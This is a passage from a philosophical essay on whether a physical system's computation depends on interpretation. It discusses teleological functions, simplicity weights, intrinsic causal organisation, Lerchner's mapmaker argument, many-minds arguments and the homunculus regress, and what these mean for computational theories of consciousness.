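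Fresco and colleagues use teleological functions to choose between AND and OR, illustrating this with an imaginary species of plankton. Each animal has two light receptors, each of which detects darkness, dim light or bright light. The animal drifts if both receptors detect darkness, swims upward if both detect bright light, and otherwise moves sideways. This has the same structure as the three-band gate, with light levels in place of input voltages and movements in place of output voltages.

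If the behaviour evolved because food collects near the surface, the relevant difference is between swimming upward and not. The animal swims upward only when both receptors detect bright light, so its nervous system computes AND. If the behaviour instead evolved because it carried animals away from crowds of competitors, the relevant difference is between drifting and doing anything else. The animal does something other than drift when either receptor detects any light at all, so its nervous system computes OR. One view is that an investigator should look inside the animal first, and consider its wider surroundings only if the inside leaves the matter open. A later part of the nervous system may respond only to the AND grouping, which would settle the question inside the animal unless that part also has several possible readings.

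This proposal has an advantage over a plain description of what the device does, because it allows for mistakes. If an animal swims to the surface in the dark, its nervous system has made a mistake by the standard its history provides. A table of actual inputs and outputs would include the event as one more row, with nothing to mark it as an error.

Fresco and colleagues accept the method's surprising consequences. Suppose half the plankton drift to another continent, where the part that once used the AND output still helps the animals survive, but no longer by using that output. Their nervous systems then compute nothing there, although they are physically the same as before. Or suppose a new component appears by chance in one animal and exactly duplicates a component that evolved in another. The two animals are physically identical, but only the second has the function of computing OR,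 until the new component has helped the first animal survive for long enough to acquire a function of its own.

Biologists can accept this, since "function" refers partly to the past. It is much harder to accept for experience. If what an animal feels depends on which function its brain computes, two physically identical animals in the same surroundings could have different feelings because their ancestors led different lives.

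Fresco and colleagues also limit their proposal to grouping. Natural selection favoured plankton that swam upward in bright light, and it would have favoured the same animals whether a scientist wrote bright light as 1 or as 0. Evolutionary history therefore doesn't determine the labels, as Fresco and colleagues acknowledge in a note. It might not determine the grouping either, since one could say that the plankton evolved a single response with three levels, which is useful for both feeding and dispersing. Their answer is that a biologist who wants to explain feeding has more reason to mention AND than the full table. That is a good reason to use one description in an explanation, but it doesn't obviously make the other description false.

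It is also unclear whether evolution selects for computing at all. The same computation can run on voltages or water pressure, while natural selection acts on particular tissues with particular physical effects. This suggests that nothing could have the function of computing. Coelho Mollo examines the problem in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?* and thinks that a closer look at what gives computing systems their functions resolves it.

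### The simplest reading

One could instead compare the readings and choose the best. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believed, wanted and meant. He proposed looking for the interpretation that best satisfies certain constraints, for example that Karl's beliefs should mostly fit his evidence and that his actions should make sense given his beliefs and desires. In the 1980s Lewis added that some properties are more natural than others and that, other things being equal, an interpretation is better if it uses the more natural ones. The word "green" is then more likely to mean green than to mean green until next Tuesday and blue afterwards.

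This explains what is wrong with Putnam's reading of the rock, which uses lists of unrelated physical states, and it counts against a reading that draws a line through the middle of a voltage band. It doesn't settle how to read the three-band gate, because the AND and OR readings both group neighbouring voltages together, and neither dividing line is more natural than the other. For the labels, one could argue that numbers should be proportional to the physical quantities that carry them, which would favour Ruth's labels over Omar's. But proportionality is itself a convention, and slide rules use a different one, in which lengths are proportional to the logarithms of the numbers.

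In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik proposes to keep all the readings and give them different weights. He would multiply the moral value of each computation that a system could count as performing by the weight of that reading, then add up the results. A reading gets more weight if it is simple and fits what the system would have done in other conditions or with other inputs. He suggests measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in binary digits of the shortest program that turns a description of the physical states into a description of the computational ones. If that length is *K*, the weight is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, so a reading whose program is ten digits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight.

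This works well against contrived readings, whose programs must contain a long list of labels, but much less well on the lamp box. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and changing the language can add or remove up to a fixed number of digits. That makes no practical difference when one reading needs a million more digits than another. But the readings of the box differ by one short instruction, such as "swap 0 and 1", so an investigator can choose a language in which the swapped reading is the shorter one. The measure therefore leaves open which reading of the box is correct.

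Simplicity can do more to single out one reading when an investigator considers a whole system. Tomasik imagines a machine that learns from rewards. Over three repetitions of an action, its reward register holds 0011, 0110 and 0111, and the machine keeps repeating the action. Over the next three, the register holds 1111, 1011 and 1000, and the machine then avoids the action. If the digits are ordinary binary numbers, the rewards were 3, 6 and 7, followed by 15, 11 and 8, and it's puzzling that the machine stopped. But computers often use a different code, in which a number starting with 1 is negative. The later rewards are then −1, −5 and −8, and the behaviour makes sense. What the machine does is evidence of how to read its digits, much as Karl's actions are evidence in Lewis's example.

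Tomasik acknowledges that his weights are a problem because they favour the simplest computations, which are everywhere. Any process can be read as a machine that moves from the state "before noon" to the state "after noon". He considers giving such computations very little value, or accepting that they matter more in total than human minds do. He then tries favouring readings that predict the system's physical behaviour in detail, but the best reading may then be the laws of physics, which would not help identify a mind.

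These weights suit Tomasik because he doesn't believe there is a further fact about what a system feels. For him, calling something conscious is a judgement people make about a physical system, so it can be a matter of degree and partly of choice. Someone who believes a toothache is a definite event can't use the weights in the same way. She would have to explain why the pain's existence or character should depend on which description of the brain is shortest.

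### The system's own dynamics

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) look for a computation that belongs to a system regardless of how anyone interprets it. They set two conditions that a computational property must meet to be a candidate for explaining consciousness.

On one proposal, a property that singles out the brain's own computation must stay the same under every relabelling that preserves how the system changes and responds. For example, the angles of a triangle drawn on a graph and the ratios of its sides don't change if somebody swaps the axes, whereas which side of a coin counts as "heads" is a convention. The property must also belong to an organised set of variables that constrain one another, and it must be detectable when an experimenter intervenes on them. A recording of a brain's activity fails because changing one moment of the recording has no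 effect on the next. A lookup table that stores the right answer for every input also fails, because it lacks parts that influence one another.

The box's adding fails the first condition because it doesn't survive relabelling, but the pattern its readings share passes. Neither device has variables that constrain one another, because signals run only from input to output. Ma and Kanai give the Hopfield network as an example that meets both conditions. It is a set of simple units that all influence one another and settle into one of several stable patterns. If an experimenter flips one unit, the network may correct the change or settle into another pattern. Renaming the units doesn't change this behaviour. Ma and Kanai add that the network isn't a likely candidate for consciousness, because theories of consciousness usually require much more.

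So far this is close to the structural reply, which left the grouping open. Ma and Kanai address grouping by separating three kinds of choice an investigator makes, which they call tiers.

| Tier | What the investigator chooses | In the three-band gate | What settles it, according to Ma and Kanai |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | Labels | Whether high stands for 1 or 0 | Nothing but convention |
| ii | Boundary, variables and possible interventions | Whether to include the robotic arm, and whether to measure voltage or temperature | Theory, which experiments can show to be wrong |
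| iii | Grain, or how finely to divide the states | Whether to count two bands or three | The system's own responses, once the tier ii choices are in place |

They think that critics such as Lerchner, who holds that someone must always assign a computer's symbols, are right about labels but wrong to extend the point to grain. Any prediction made with one set of labels can be made with another, so labels can't be mistaken, but a choice of variables can be, because it may predict effects that don't occur.

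To choose a grain, they suggest measures such as effective information, which the neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed. An experimenter sets the system to each of its possible states equally often and measures, in bits, how much its next state reveals about the setting. For a device that always responds the same way to the same setting, this amount depends only on how varied its outputs are. The three-band gate has nine settings. One produces a high output, one a low output and seven a middling output, which gives about 0.99 bits. With two groups, the gate has only four settings. AND gives 1 in one of them and OR gives 0 in one of them, so each scores about 0.81 bits. The measure therefore favors the full table with three digits, as Dewhurst did, and ranks AND and OR equally. It gives every reading of the lamp box the same score because it doesn't depend on the labels.

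Effective information can be higher for a coarser description than for a finer one. Suppose a cell has four states. From any of the first three, it is equally likely to go next to each of those three, and once in the fourth it stays there. The four-state description scores 0.81 bits. Grouping the first three states into one leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself, and raises the score to 1 bit. In a noisy brain, then, groups of neurons might score higher than single neurons, or neurons higher than molecules, and this would be a fact about the brain that didn't depend on anyone's interests.

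Integrated information theory goes further by identifying consciousness with the structure of causes and effects that a system has upon itself. Under its exclusion rule, only the grain at which this integrated cause-effect power is greatest contributes to consciousness. The theory's supporters apply the rule to boundaries as well, so the system's causal structure also determines which neurons belong to the conscious whole and which merely affect it. The gate and the box have no such power over themselves because their signals never return, so the rule has nothing to choose between in them. In a brain, where signals loop back constantly, it would select a single grain unless there was an exact tie. Nobody could carry out the full search, because each added neuron doubles the number of possible groups of neurons, but that doesn't mean no answer exists.

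Ma and Kanai don't adopt the theory, and they admit that nothing in their account makes a system determine its own boundary or variables. They rely on experiments to constrain those choices. The three-band gate shows how weak that constraint can be. Someone who groups middling voltages with low ones predicts a high output only when both inputs are high, while someone who groups them with high ones predicts a low output only when both inputs are low. Both are always right, though each grouping leaves something out. If an investigator treats the division into bands as a question of grain, maximizing effective information gives three bands, but if she treats it as part of her choice of variables, experiments may not settle the division.

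It's also unsettled which measure to use. Effective information and integrated information can favour different grains in the same system, and Ma and Kanai say that the choice between them depends on what one takes consciousness to be. They expect evidence from neuroscience to help. Some theories place consciousness mainly towards the back of the cortex and others involve the front, so researchers can disturb each area and see what happens to people's experience. Ma and Kanai concede that it's harder to test whether single neurons or whole populations matter. An experimenter could, in principle, change which neurons fire while keeping the population's total activity the same, and ask the subject whether anything looked different. The answer would show whether the change affects what people say. Whether it also affects what they feel would depend on how closely reports follow experience, which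 the measures of grain don't show.

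## Does open interpretation show that consciousness is not computation?

Every proposal for singling out the brain's own computation leaves some choice open, or closes it with a rule that a functionalist would still have to defend. Critics of computational functionalism think this gives them a short argument against it:

1. Which experience a person is having is a definite fact, however anyone reads her brain.
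2. Which computation her brain is carrying out depends on how somebody reads it.
3. So having the experience is not the same thing as carrying out the computation.

If both premises are true, consciousness is not computation. By the same reasoning, a mountain's height isn't the number on the map, because the number changes when a surveyor switches from metres to feet and the height doesn't. A functionalist can reject the second premise by arguing that a computation is more like the height than the number, and stays the same when the interpretation changes. She can also reject the first by arguing that experience is less definite than it seems.

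The second premise could mean that no computation happens until somebody supplies a reading, or that the brain carries out every computation that an acceptable reading assigns to it, all at once. Lerchner takes it the first way and adds that only a conscious being can supply a reading, so he has little need of the first premise. If it is taken the second way, functionalism seems to imply a separate mind for each computation of the right kind. *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* (Stoica, 2023) and *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation* (Hemmo and Shenker, 2022) rely on the first premise in the form that a person has only one mind. McLean, who invented the alien investigator, uses both premises as they stand.

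### A symphony or a list of share prices

Lerchner imagines a device that steps through a series of stable voltages. The laws of physics fix the series, but one observer can pair the voltages with notes and get Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, while another pairs them with share prices and gets a record of trading. He says the series could also be the melody played backward, or noise if someone divided up the voltages differently. Nothing in the voltages favours any of these readings.

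The symphony's first four notes show how much freedom an observer really has. Suppose the device produces them as follows.

| Step | Voltage | Read as notes | Read as share prices | Notes needed for the tune backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | G | 50 | E flat |
| 2 | 3 | G | 50 | G |
| 3 | 3 | G | 50 | G |
| 4 | 1 | E flat | 47 | G |

Reading the voltages as share prices gives each voltage one label throughout. Reading them as the tune played backward does not, because 3 volts would have to stand for E flat at the first step and for G at the second. An observer could change her labels from step to step, but that is the trick Putnam used on the rock. She could also read the steps in reverse, but her notes would then no longer follow the order in which the device produces its states. So every fixed set of labels preserves a pattern, here three identical states followed by a different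 one. The paradox shows that the device doesn't determine what its voltages stand for, but Lerchner overstates how many readings the device allows.

On the usual account of implementation, a mapping links a physical state to an abstract state, such as "red" or "pain". Lerchner's main argument is that the abstract state is a concept, and that a concept exists only in a creature that has formed it from experience. On his view, a creature forms the concept of red by seeing many red things and keeping only what they share. A program that sorts pictures into clusters has found a statistical regularity, but Lerchner denies that it has the concept of red, because it has no experience of red.

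Lerchner therefore concludes that the mapping must be an association in the mind of a conscious creature, whom he calls the mapmaker. The mapmaker assigns continuous physical states to a finite set of symbols, an act Lerchner calls alphabetization. He accepts that a transistor can settle into a stable voltage by itself. But a drift from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical change, and he thinks the computation leaves it out because the mapmaker has decided to treat the two voltages as the same.

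Functionalists explain the mind by starting with physics, building computation on it and expecting consciousness to result. Lerchner instead puts consciousness directly after physics, followed by concepts and then computation. If he is right, a program cannot produce an experiencing subject, because computation depends on one already existing.

Lerchner also argues from causes. In a computer that simulates a person in pain, a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and it would switch the same way if the symbols stood for nothing. When a real person says "I am in pain", her pain must help produce the sound, so Lerchner concludes that pain is physical. A graphics chip can simulate photosynthesis perfectly without making any glucose, and he thinks a simulated brain likewise lacks experience. He argues that adding cameras and arms wouldn't give the computer experience, just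 as connecting a weather model to live instruments doesn't turn it into weather.

### Does the mapmaker have to come first?

Ma and Kanai grant Lerchner's point about labels, but they think critics like him confuse the interpretation of a system with its causal organisation. Engineers decide which voltages to call "1", but the physics of the finished circuit determines whether a given voltage opens the next gate. A scientist who describes this organisation has to choose what to measure, but her choice doesn't create the organisation. Ma and Kanai add that the melody paradox, like Putnam's reading of the rock, covers only a single run.

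I think this reply identifies the weak step in Lerchner's argument. If computing means manipulating symbols that stand for concepts in somebody's mind, then computation needs a mind, but only because of his definition. Meteorologists call an Atlantic storm a hurricane once its sustained winds reach 119 kilometres an hour. That threshold is a convention, and only creatures like us have the concept, but hurricanes flattened forests long before anyone studied the weather. Similarly, Lerchner's account may explain where our concept of computation comes from without showing that computation itself needs a mapmaker.

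A drift from 2.0 to 2.1 volts makes no difference in an ordinary chip because the next transistor responds to both voltages in nearly the same way, and that doesn't depend on a mapmaker either. Lerchner has a better case with the three-band gate, which responds differently to low and middling voltages that an observer may choose to group together. But that argument is about grouping, and it doesn't require the observer to be conscious before any computation can occur.

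The argument from causes would apply to brains too. A channel in a nerve cell's membrane opens because the voltage across the membrane changes, and we can explain this without mentioning pain. Lerchner can answer that in a brain the physical process is the pain, so the pain does cause the report. But a functionalist can likewise say that the organised activity of a chip's circuits is the pain. Both sides then agree that experience has physical effects, but they still disagree about whether it consists in a particular kind of physical process or in an organisation that different materials can share.

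The glucose example doesn't settle this either. A simulated leaf makes no sugar, but a simulated calculator produces real sums and a simulated chess player makes real moves. Functionalists think consciousness is more like a sum than like sugar, and the example only illustrates the opposite opinion.

Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but says his findings don't reflect the company's views (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026). Other researchers there have treated the question as open. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) think the disagreement is largely about how finely one must describe a system to capture what its experience depends on. They distinguish five levels of description, which are behaviour, computation, intrinsic causal structure, the living organism, and the organism together with its environment.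 On this approach, Lerchner has to show that nothing at the level of computation or causal structure is enough for consciousness, and his point about labels shows this only for descriptions that contain labels.

### One computer, many thoughts

Stoica, a theoretical physicist in Bucharest, argues that the question of what number a computer is thinking about has no answer. His argument doesn't require a conscious mapmaker. His first example is a device with a knob, a switch and a pointer, each with two positions. The pointer moves to its second position only when the knob is in its second position and the switch is in its first. An investigator can call either position of each part "true", so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to label the device, and under each labeling it computes a different logical function. Engineers routinely use this freedom. For example, a processor's adding circuit can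 also subtract if the second number is in a suitable code.

Stoica then removes nearly all limits on how a computer can be interpreted. In computer science, one machine simulates another if their states can be matched so that their steps correspond, even if the machines work very differently inside. A machine with three internal states and nine symbols can simulate any other machine, and so can one with eighteen states and two symbols. Stoica argues that a simulated computation is as genuine as any other, so a computer working on one input is also working on every other possible input, under different codes. He demonstrates this with a program that computes the answer for one input and then decodes it into the answers for all the others. It would follow that a computer that could think would have many thoughts at once, some of them contradictory, and nothing would make one of them the real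 one.

The lamp box shows what such a decoding involves. When the switches are set to 2 and 1, the lamps show 3. An observer can read the same event as 2 + 2 = 4 if she swaps 0 and 1 on the second pair of switches and on all three lamps. But under those labels the box gives 4 for 0 and 0, so it isn't adding. To read every event as a different correct sum, she has to choose new labels each time, and she must know the answer before she can choose them. In general, a decoder that turns the sum of one pair of numbers into the sum of another has to add the difference between the two sums. By the rule that Aaronson applied to the waterfall, it is therefore the decoder that computes the new sum.

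Stoica could reply that if we allowed only readings that match a machine's inner structure, no machine could simulate all the others, and programmable computers would be impossible. That is a good reason for computer scientists to define simulation broadly, since they want to know which problems a machine can solve. But a theory of consciousness may depend on how the machine gets its answers, so a functionalist can use a narrower definition, such as Chalmers's, which requires separate parts that affect one another in the right way.

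According to Stoica, either a physical system that has a mind has many contradictory minds at once, or thinking isn't computation. He rejects the first option for human beings with an argument from probability, which each of us applies to our own case. Such an argument might start from the fact that a person's thoughts fit together and fit her surroundings. If her brain supported a mind for every possible reading, most of these minds would presumably be jumbled, and it would be extremely unlikely that she is one of the orderly ones.

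This objection is reasonable against unlimited readings but much weaker against a few systematic ones, because a mind that differed from hers only in its labels would be just as orderly. It also assumes that she should think of herself as a random pick from all the minds in her brain, which a functionalist needn't accept.

### Two minds in the same voltages

Shagrir derives two minds from much stricter readings. He starts with two kinds of three-band gate. One computes AND or OR, depending on how the bands are grouped, and the other computes AND under both groupings. An engineer can connect four gates in a row so that the second and fourth are of the kind that can compute either AND or OR.

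| Gate | Only high as 1 | Middling and high as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | AND | AND |
| Second | AND | OR |
| Third | AND | AND |
| Fourth | AND | OR |

Each observer uses one threshold between 0 and 1 for the whole row. Since the construction works for circuits of any size, Shagrir thinks an engineer could in principle extend it to a system as complex as a mind. If carrying out a certain computation is enough for having a mind, one device could then carry out two such computations and have two minds. He admits that he has no proof, partly because nobody knows which computations would be enough.

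In a second version, the two computations belong to minds of the same kind that are in different states at the same moment. One mind might be seeing a wholly red ball and the other a wholly blue one. Neither mind sees both colours, so there is no contradictory experience, and the two minds don't have to know about each other.

Chalmers had already allowed that one piece of matter could support two minds, and gave the example of a future computer running two complex AI programs. That seems much less strange than Shagrir's device, since the two programs could use different parts of the machine's memory, while both minds in the device would use every gate. In *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds?* (2012), Shagrir argues that a case like his device creates three difficulties for functionalists.

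The first difficulty is about knowledge. The device has one body, and if it says "red" and picks up the red ball, the mind that sees blue is mistaken about the world and has no influence on what the body does. A person would then have to explain how she knows that she isn't such a mind. The second difficulty is about how minds depend on matter. The two minds share every physical fact, so no physical difference could explain why one sees red and the other blue. The third is that computation would be a poor foundation for psychology if describing a brain's computations didn't tell us which mind we were studying.

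Hemmo and Shenker think real brains face the same difficulty, which they call the many-minds problem. It rests on what they call the multiple-computations theorem, which holds that some systems complex enough to compute carry out more than one computation at a time, even on the stricter accounts of implementation. This is a weaker claim than Putnam's, that everything computes everything.

Hemmo and Shenker derive this from statistical mechanics, which explains how large things behave by how their particles behave. A system's microstate is its exact physical condition at a moment. Physicists group microstates that are alike in some respect, such as how energy is spread among the particles, into a macrostate. Microstates can be alike in infinitely many respects, so there are infinitely many ways to group them. A voltmeter responds to one grouping, and a device that measures volume responds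 to another. Each microstate belongs to a macrostate under every grouping, and Hemmo and Shenker hold that physics makes none of the groupings more real than the rest. Someone who says that a machine contains 0s and 1s has picked one grouping and named its macrostates.

The theorem is about computations, so it does not by itself show that a brain has many minds. That would require at least two of the brain's computations to be of a kind that is enough for a mind, and nobody has shown this for any human brain. Most of a brain's computations may be as simple as a clock's.

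Hemmo and Shenker also argue that a brain's surroundings can't select one of its computations. A muscle might respond to only some of the brain's macrostates, but the muscle's own microstates can also be grouped into macrostates in infinitely many ways. Something else would then have to select the right grouping, and so on without end. They conclude that anyone who ends this regress by declaring one grouping special is adding a fact that isn't physical.

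Hemmo and Shenker's own solution is an older theory, which holds that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of physical state. A toothache is one particular physical feature of the brain, so nothing has to select it. They explain in a similar way why someone who looks at her laptop sees a word processor and not one of the machine's other computations. She is a physical system too, and her senses respond to some features of the laptop and not to others. They accept that nothing without the same physical feature could have a toothache, which rules out silicon minds unless silicon can have that feature.

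A functionalist could similarly say that a toothache is identical with a certain causal organisation, and that an identity doesn't need anything to select it. Hemmo and Shenker would object that an organisation which different materials can share is not a physical kind. But neither theory specifies which feature or organisation the toothache is, and defenders of both have to find out from people who have toothaches.

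### Would a second mind be so surprising?

Hemmo and Shenker's evidence that each of us has one mind is that it seems that way to us. But if a brain supported two minds that were unaware of each other, each would also seem to itself to be alone. So a person's impression that she is the only one there can't count against the possibility Shagrir raises.

Some philosophers think there are actual cases of two minds in one human being. In the second half of the twentieth century, surgeons treated some people with epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the large bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. Schechter, in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, argues that some of these patients have more than one conscious mind. The minds she describes belong mainly to different halves of the brain, so these cases don't show that two minds could share the same cells, but they make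 it less obvious that a human being can have only one mind.

Blackmon (2016), in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, goes further and argues that ordinary brains host many minds at once. He assumes that minds depend on the intrinsic physical properties of things like brains. Some people remain conscious, though impaired, after surgeons remove or disconnect half of the brain. If the remaining half is conscious because of its own physical properties, and it had nearly the same properties before the operation, it seems to have been conscious already, inside a larger brain that was conscious too.

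Blackmon's premise doesn't mention computation. It is close to the physical views that Lerchner, and Hemmo and Shenker, offer in place of functionalism, so the many-minds problem arises for those views too. One could avoid it by adding a rule that overlapping systems can't all be conscious, as integrated information theory does when it counts only the system with the greatest cause-effect power. Such a rule would exclude the conscious half-brain, and a functionalist could adopt a similar rule to exclude one of Shagrir's two minds. She would need a reason for the rule besides wanting one mind per person.

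### Facts about experience that are not sharp

The first premise, that experience is definite, is less simple than it looks, because some facts about experience may be vague. Someone falling asleep may not stop being conscious at any exact moment, and someone who glances at a speckled hen may not experience an exact number of speckles. But this vagueness doesn't depend on how anyone reads the brain. Ruth and Omar can agree that someone is half asleep, and neither can make her more awake by describing her brain differently.

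A functionalist who rejects the premise must hold the stronger view that which experience a person is having, or whether she is having any, depends partly on how people choose to describe her. Brian Tomasik, who proposed weighting the readings of a system by their simplicity, accepts something like this. Illusionists reject the premise for a different reason. They want to explain why people believe and say that they have phenomenal consciousness, and they can use any description of the brain that helps, as biologists do when they explain how a locust escapes. A brain with two good readings troubles them no more than a heart that a doctor can describe as a pump or as a source of hormones.

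The argument does not count against these views, but few people will adopt them because of it. Someone with a toothache is likely to be surer that it is definitely happening than she is of any theory of computation. Chandaria and colleagues set aside views on which there is no discoverable link between a system's organisation and its experience. They say they do this for methodological rather than metaphysical reasons, since such views would leave nothing to investigate.

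A functionalist could also take a middle position, that experience is definite where all the acceptable readings agree and indefinite where they differ. If two readings of a visual area differed only in how many speckles it represents, the person's experience of the hen might have no exact number of speckles. This position fits cases where experience already seems blurred. It fails for Shagrir's red and blue minds, because an experience indefinite between a wholly red ball and a wholly blue one would be unlike anything we know.

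### Which kinds of functionalism fail

The argument has very different effects on different versions of computational functionalism.

| What experience depends on, according to the functionalist | What the argument shows |
|---|---|
| Which numbers or symbols the brain's states stand for | This version is false if experience is definite, because relabelling changes the symbols and nothing in the brain |
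| Whether some mapping, however contrived, matches the brain to the right program | This version is false for the same reason, and it also makes rocks conscious |
| Causal organisation, at any level of detail | Relabelling does no harm, but two groupings that both have the right organisation produce two minds |
| Causal organisation, at one level of detail that a rule picks out | The argument fails if the rule is correct and picks out one level |
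| Causal organisation, where consciousness has no sharp facts | The argument fails because its first premise is false |

Putnam's early functionalism comes close to the second version. It identified a mental state by its place in a table of transitions, and it didn't require the machine's causal organisation to match the table's structure in any detail. Chalmers holds something like the third version, since he ties experience to fine-grained causal organisation and accepts that one system may have several minds. Ma and Kanai defend the fourth, but say that scientists must first choose the boundary and the variables. They describe it as an addition to Chalmers's view.

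They also concede that their view may not count as a kind of computational functionalism for readers who use "computation" only for symbols that somebody interprets. Part of the dispute with Lerchner is therefore about what "computation" means. The rest is about whether a silicon system with the right causal organisation would be conscious, which the argument from readings doesn't settle.

The surviving versions may also give less support to the idea of conscious computers than functionalists often hope. Ma and Kanai point out that a system can simulate a causal process at one level while lacking the organisation that matters at another. Billions of cells in a brain act on one another at the same time, whereas a conventional processor simulating them works through stored numbers in small batches. The processor's causal organisation is very different from a brain's if we count its physical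 components as its parts, but may be the same if we count the stored numbers instead. Anyone who claims that a perfect simulation of a brain would share the brain's experience has to defend counting the stored numbers as the parts.

### Metabolism is a description too

Refuting one account of consciousness doesn't support any particular alternative, and the critics disagree about what should replace it. Lerchner thinks that experience depends on a system's physical constitution, and that an artificial system with the right constitution could be conscious. Bishop and Nasuto trace his argument back to earlier writers, including Searle and Alfred Korzybski, who warned in 1933 against confusing a map with its territory. But Bishop and Nasuto themselves place more weight on metabolism, the chemical activity that keeps an organism alive, though they also leave room for artificial consciousness.

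Bishop and Nasuto answer the reply that computations are real features of mechanisms by considering Kaplan and Craver's rule that the parts of a good computational model must correspond to parts of the mechanism. Bishop and Nasuto accept that this rules out many bad descriptions, but object that an observer must still choose the states, the system's boundary and the mapping.

Describing metabolism requires the first two choices too. A biologist who says that a cell is burning sugar treats countless arrangements of molecules as the same process and decides where the cell ends. By Hemmo and Shenker's reasoning, a living cell's temperature and energy distribution are macrostates under one of infinitely many groupings. If having to choose a grouping made computation unreal, it would make metabolism unreal too, along with neurons and spikes.

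Bishop and Nasuto could correctly answer that metabolism does not depend on labels, since burning sugar releases heat whatever anyone takes the sugar to stand for. But neither does causal organisation, so the argument from relabelling gives no reason to prefer metabolism. The argument from regrouping is an equal problem for both. I conclude that open interpretation favours neither biology nor any other physical basis for consciousness.

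A better test would be to change a brain's chemistry while keeping its causal organisation the same. Chalmers imagined replacing a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips that respond to signals as the neurons did, and thought it implausible that her experience would fade while her behaviour stayed the same. Lerchner replies that the chips copy only the electrical signals. He compares them to a mechanical heart, which pumps blood but doesn't release the hormones that a living heart does.

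Whether this comparison helps him depends on what the missing chemistry does. If the missing chemistry affects how the other cells respond, the chips haven't copied the brain's causal organisation, and a functionalist can agree that the person's experience might change. If it doesn't, the person will go on saying that her tooth hurts, and neither Lerchner nor Chalmers can point to anything she does as evidence that the pain has gone or that it remains.

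## Can a mind interpret its own states without a further interpreter?

So far, everyone trying to read the brain has been an outsider, like Ruth and Omar with their record or the alien with its instruments. Clara, the brain's owner, has never seen her own voltages, but she believes she knows that she is adding up a bill and not multiplying. Perhaps her own understanding of what she is doing makes one reading of her brain correct.

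A brain might read itself by finding out what its states already mean or by giving them a meaning. For example, Clara ties a knot in her handkerchief on Monday to remind herself to buy milk, and her decision gives the knot its meaning. On Tuesday she finds the knot, can't remember what it was for, and works out that it must have been for milk. She has found out what the knot means, and she could have been wrong, because Monday's decision had already settled it. If the knot had formed by accident in the wash, it would have had no meaning for her to find out, though she could still have decided to let it stand for milk from then on.

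If nothing favours one reading of Clara's brain over another, she has no correct reading to discover, just as someone puzzling over the washing machine's knot has nothing to find out. Only the power to give her states a meaning could make one reading correct.

Clara can make the knot mean milk because she can think about milk, but something must have made that thought about milk. Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, presents this as a dilemma for computational theories of the mind. Either the mind's symbols have innate meaning, or they start out meaningless and the system has no desires or intentions with which to give them a meaning. Müller's example is the word "gold", whose use has causal links to jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks as well as to the metal. He thinks that only a speaker's desire to refer to the metal picks out the right link, and he suspects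 that this desire isn't computational.

This is a good argument against the idea that meaning begins with a decision. It is weaker against the idea that meaning comes from evolution or learning, which don't require anyone to intend anything. But as the plankton example showed, evolutionary history does not determine the labels.

### A reader in the dark room

In 1690 John Locke compared the understanding to a dark room with small openings that let in images of things outside. Suppose Clara's mind is such a room, and an image of an apple on a table falls on its wall. The image can help her reach for the apple only if something in the room looks at the wall and recognises an apple. If a little person inside her does this, we also have to explain how that person understands what they see. If they do it by forming an image in their own head, there must be a second dark room with a second viewer,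 and so on without end. Philosophers call this the homunculus regress, after the Latin for "little man".

In his 1990 address, Searle argued that computational theories of the mind covertly rely on such a reader. His example was David Marr's theory of vision, in which the visual system turns a flat pattern of light on the retina into a three-dimensional description of the surroundings. Searle asked, "Who is reading the description?", because a brain, unlike a computer, has no user to read its output.

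Searle also reports Dennett's 1978 answer, which replaces the clever reader with a team of stupider ones. Suppose a machine multiplies six by eight. We can imagine a homunculus inside who knows how to multiply, then replace him with others who can't multiply but can add six to itself seven times. We can replace those with others who only know how to convert numbers to binary and apply a simple rule to the digits. At the bottom, each homunculus only changes a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0, which a switch can do, so no reader remains.

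Searle replied that somebody still has to count the switch's positions as 0 and 1. Defenders of the computational view often grant that the machine multiplies only relative to an observer, and Searle saw no reason to treat the bottom level differently. Bishop and Nasuto agree, arguing that if a single gate computes only under a mapping, so does any logic system built from such gates.

Dennett and Searle seem to be answering different questions. Dennett explains how a brain can use a description that nothing inside it understands. Each circuit changes state when a signal arrives, and the next circuit responds to that change, whatever labels an observer uses. This doesn't explain why a state stands for one number rather than another, and Searle is right that breaking the task into smaller steps doesn't help explain it. But he is wrong to conclude that the brain needs a reader to work.

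Searle also compared vision to hammering. He saw no more reason to say that a visual system computes distance from the size of an image than to say that a nail computes how far to travel from the force of the blow and the density of the wood. The comparison overlooks the structure of the visual system, which has separate parts whose states vary with separate quantities and later parts that respond to those states, whereas no part of a nail tracks the density of the wood. The visual system therefore has the kind of causal organisation functionalists need, although that organisation does not settle which labels its states should have.

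### Interpreting the interpretation

The regress arises even if we don't imagine little people. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a pupil whose teacher asks him to keep adding 2. The pupil does well up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008 and 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher could explain "add 2" with another rule, such as "write the next number but one", but the pupil could also take that rule to mean something different after 1000. Every explanation consists of more signs, which also need interpreting. Wittgenstein inferred that interpretations can't determine meaning by themselves. He thought that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation, and that this grasp shows in what people do when they follow or break the rule.

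Hilary Putnam raised a similar difficulty for whole theories around 1980. Suppose someone takes "Paris" to refer to Rome and "Rome" to refer to Paris, and also takes "is in France" to apply to Rome and "is in Italy" to apply to Paris. On her interpretation, "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy" are both still true. By making similar changes everywhere, she can keep every true sentence true even though the words refer to the wrong things.

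One objection is that "Paris" refers to Paris because that city, not Rome, causes people to use the word. Putnam replied that this is "just more theory", because an interpreter can reinterpret the words of the objection, including "causes" and "refers", along with everything else.

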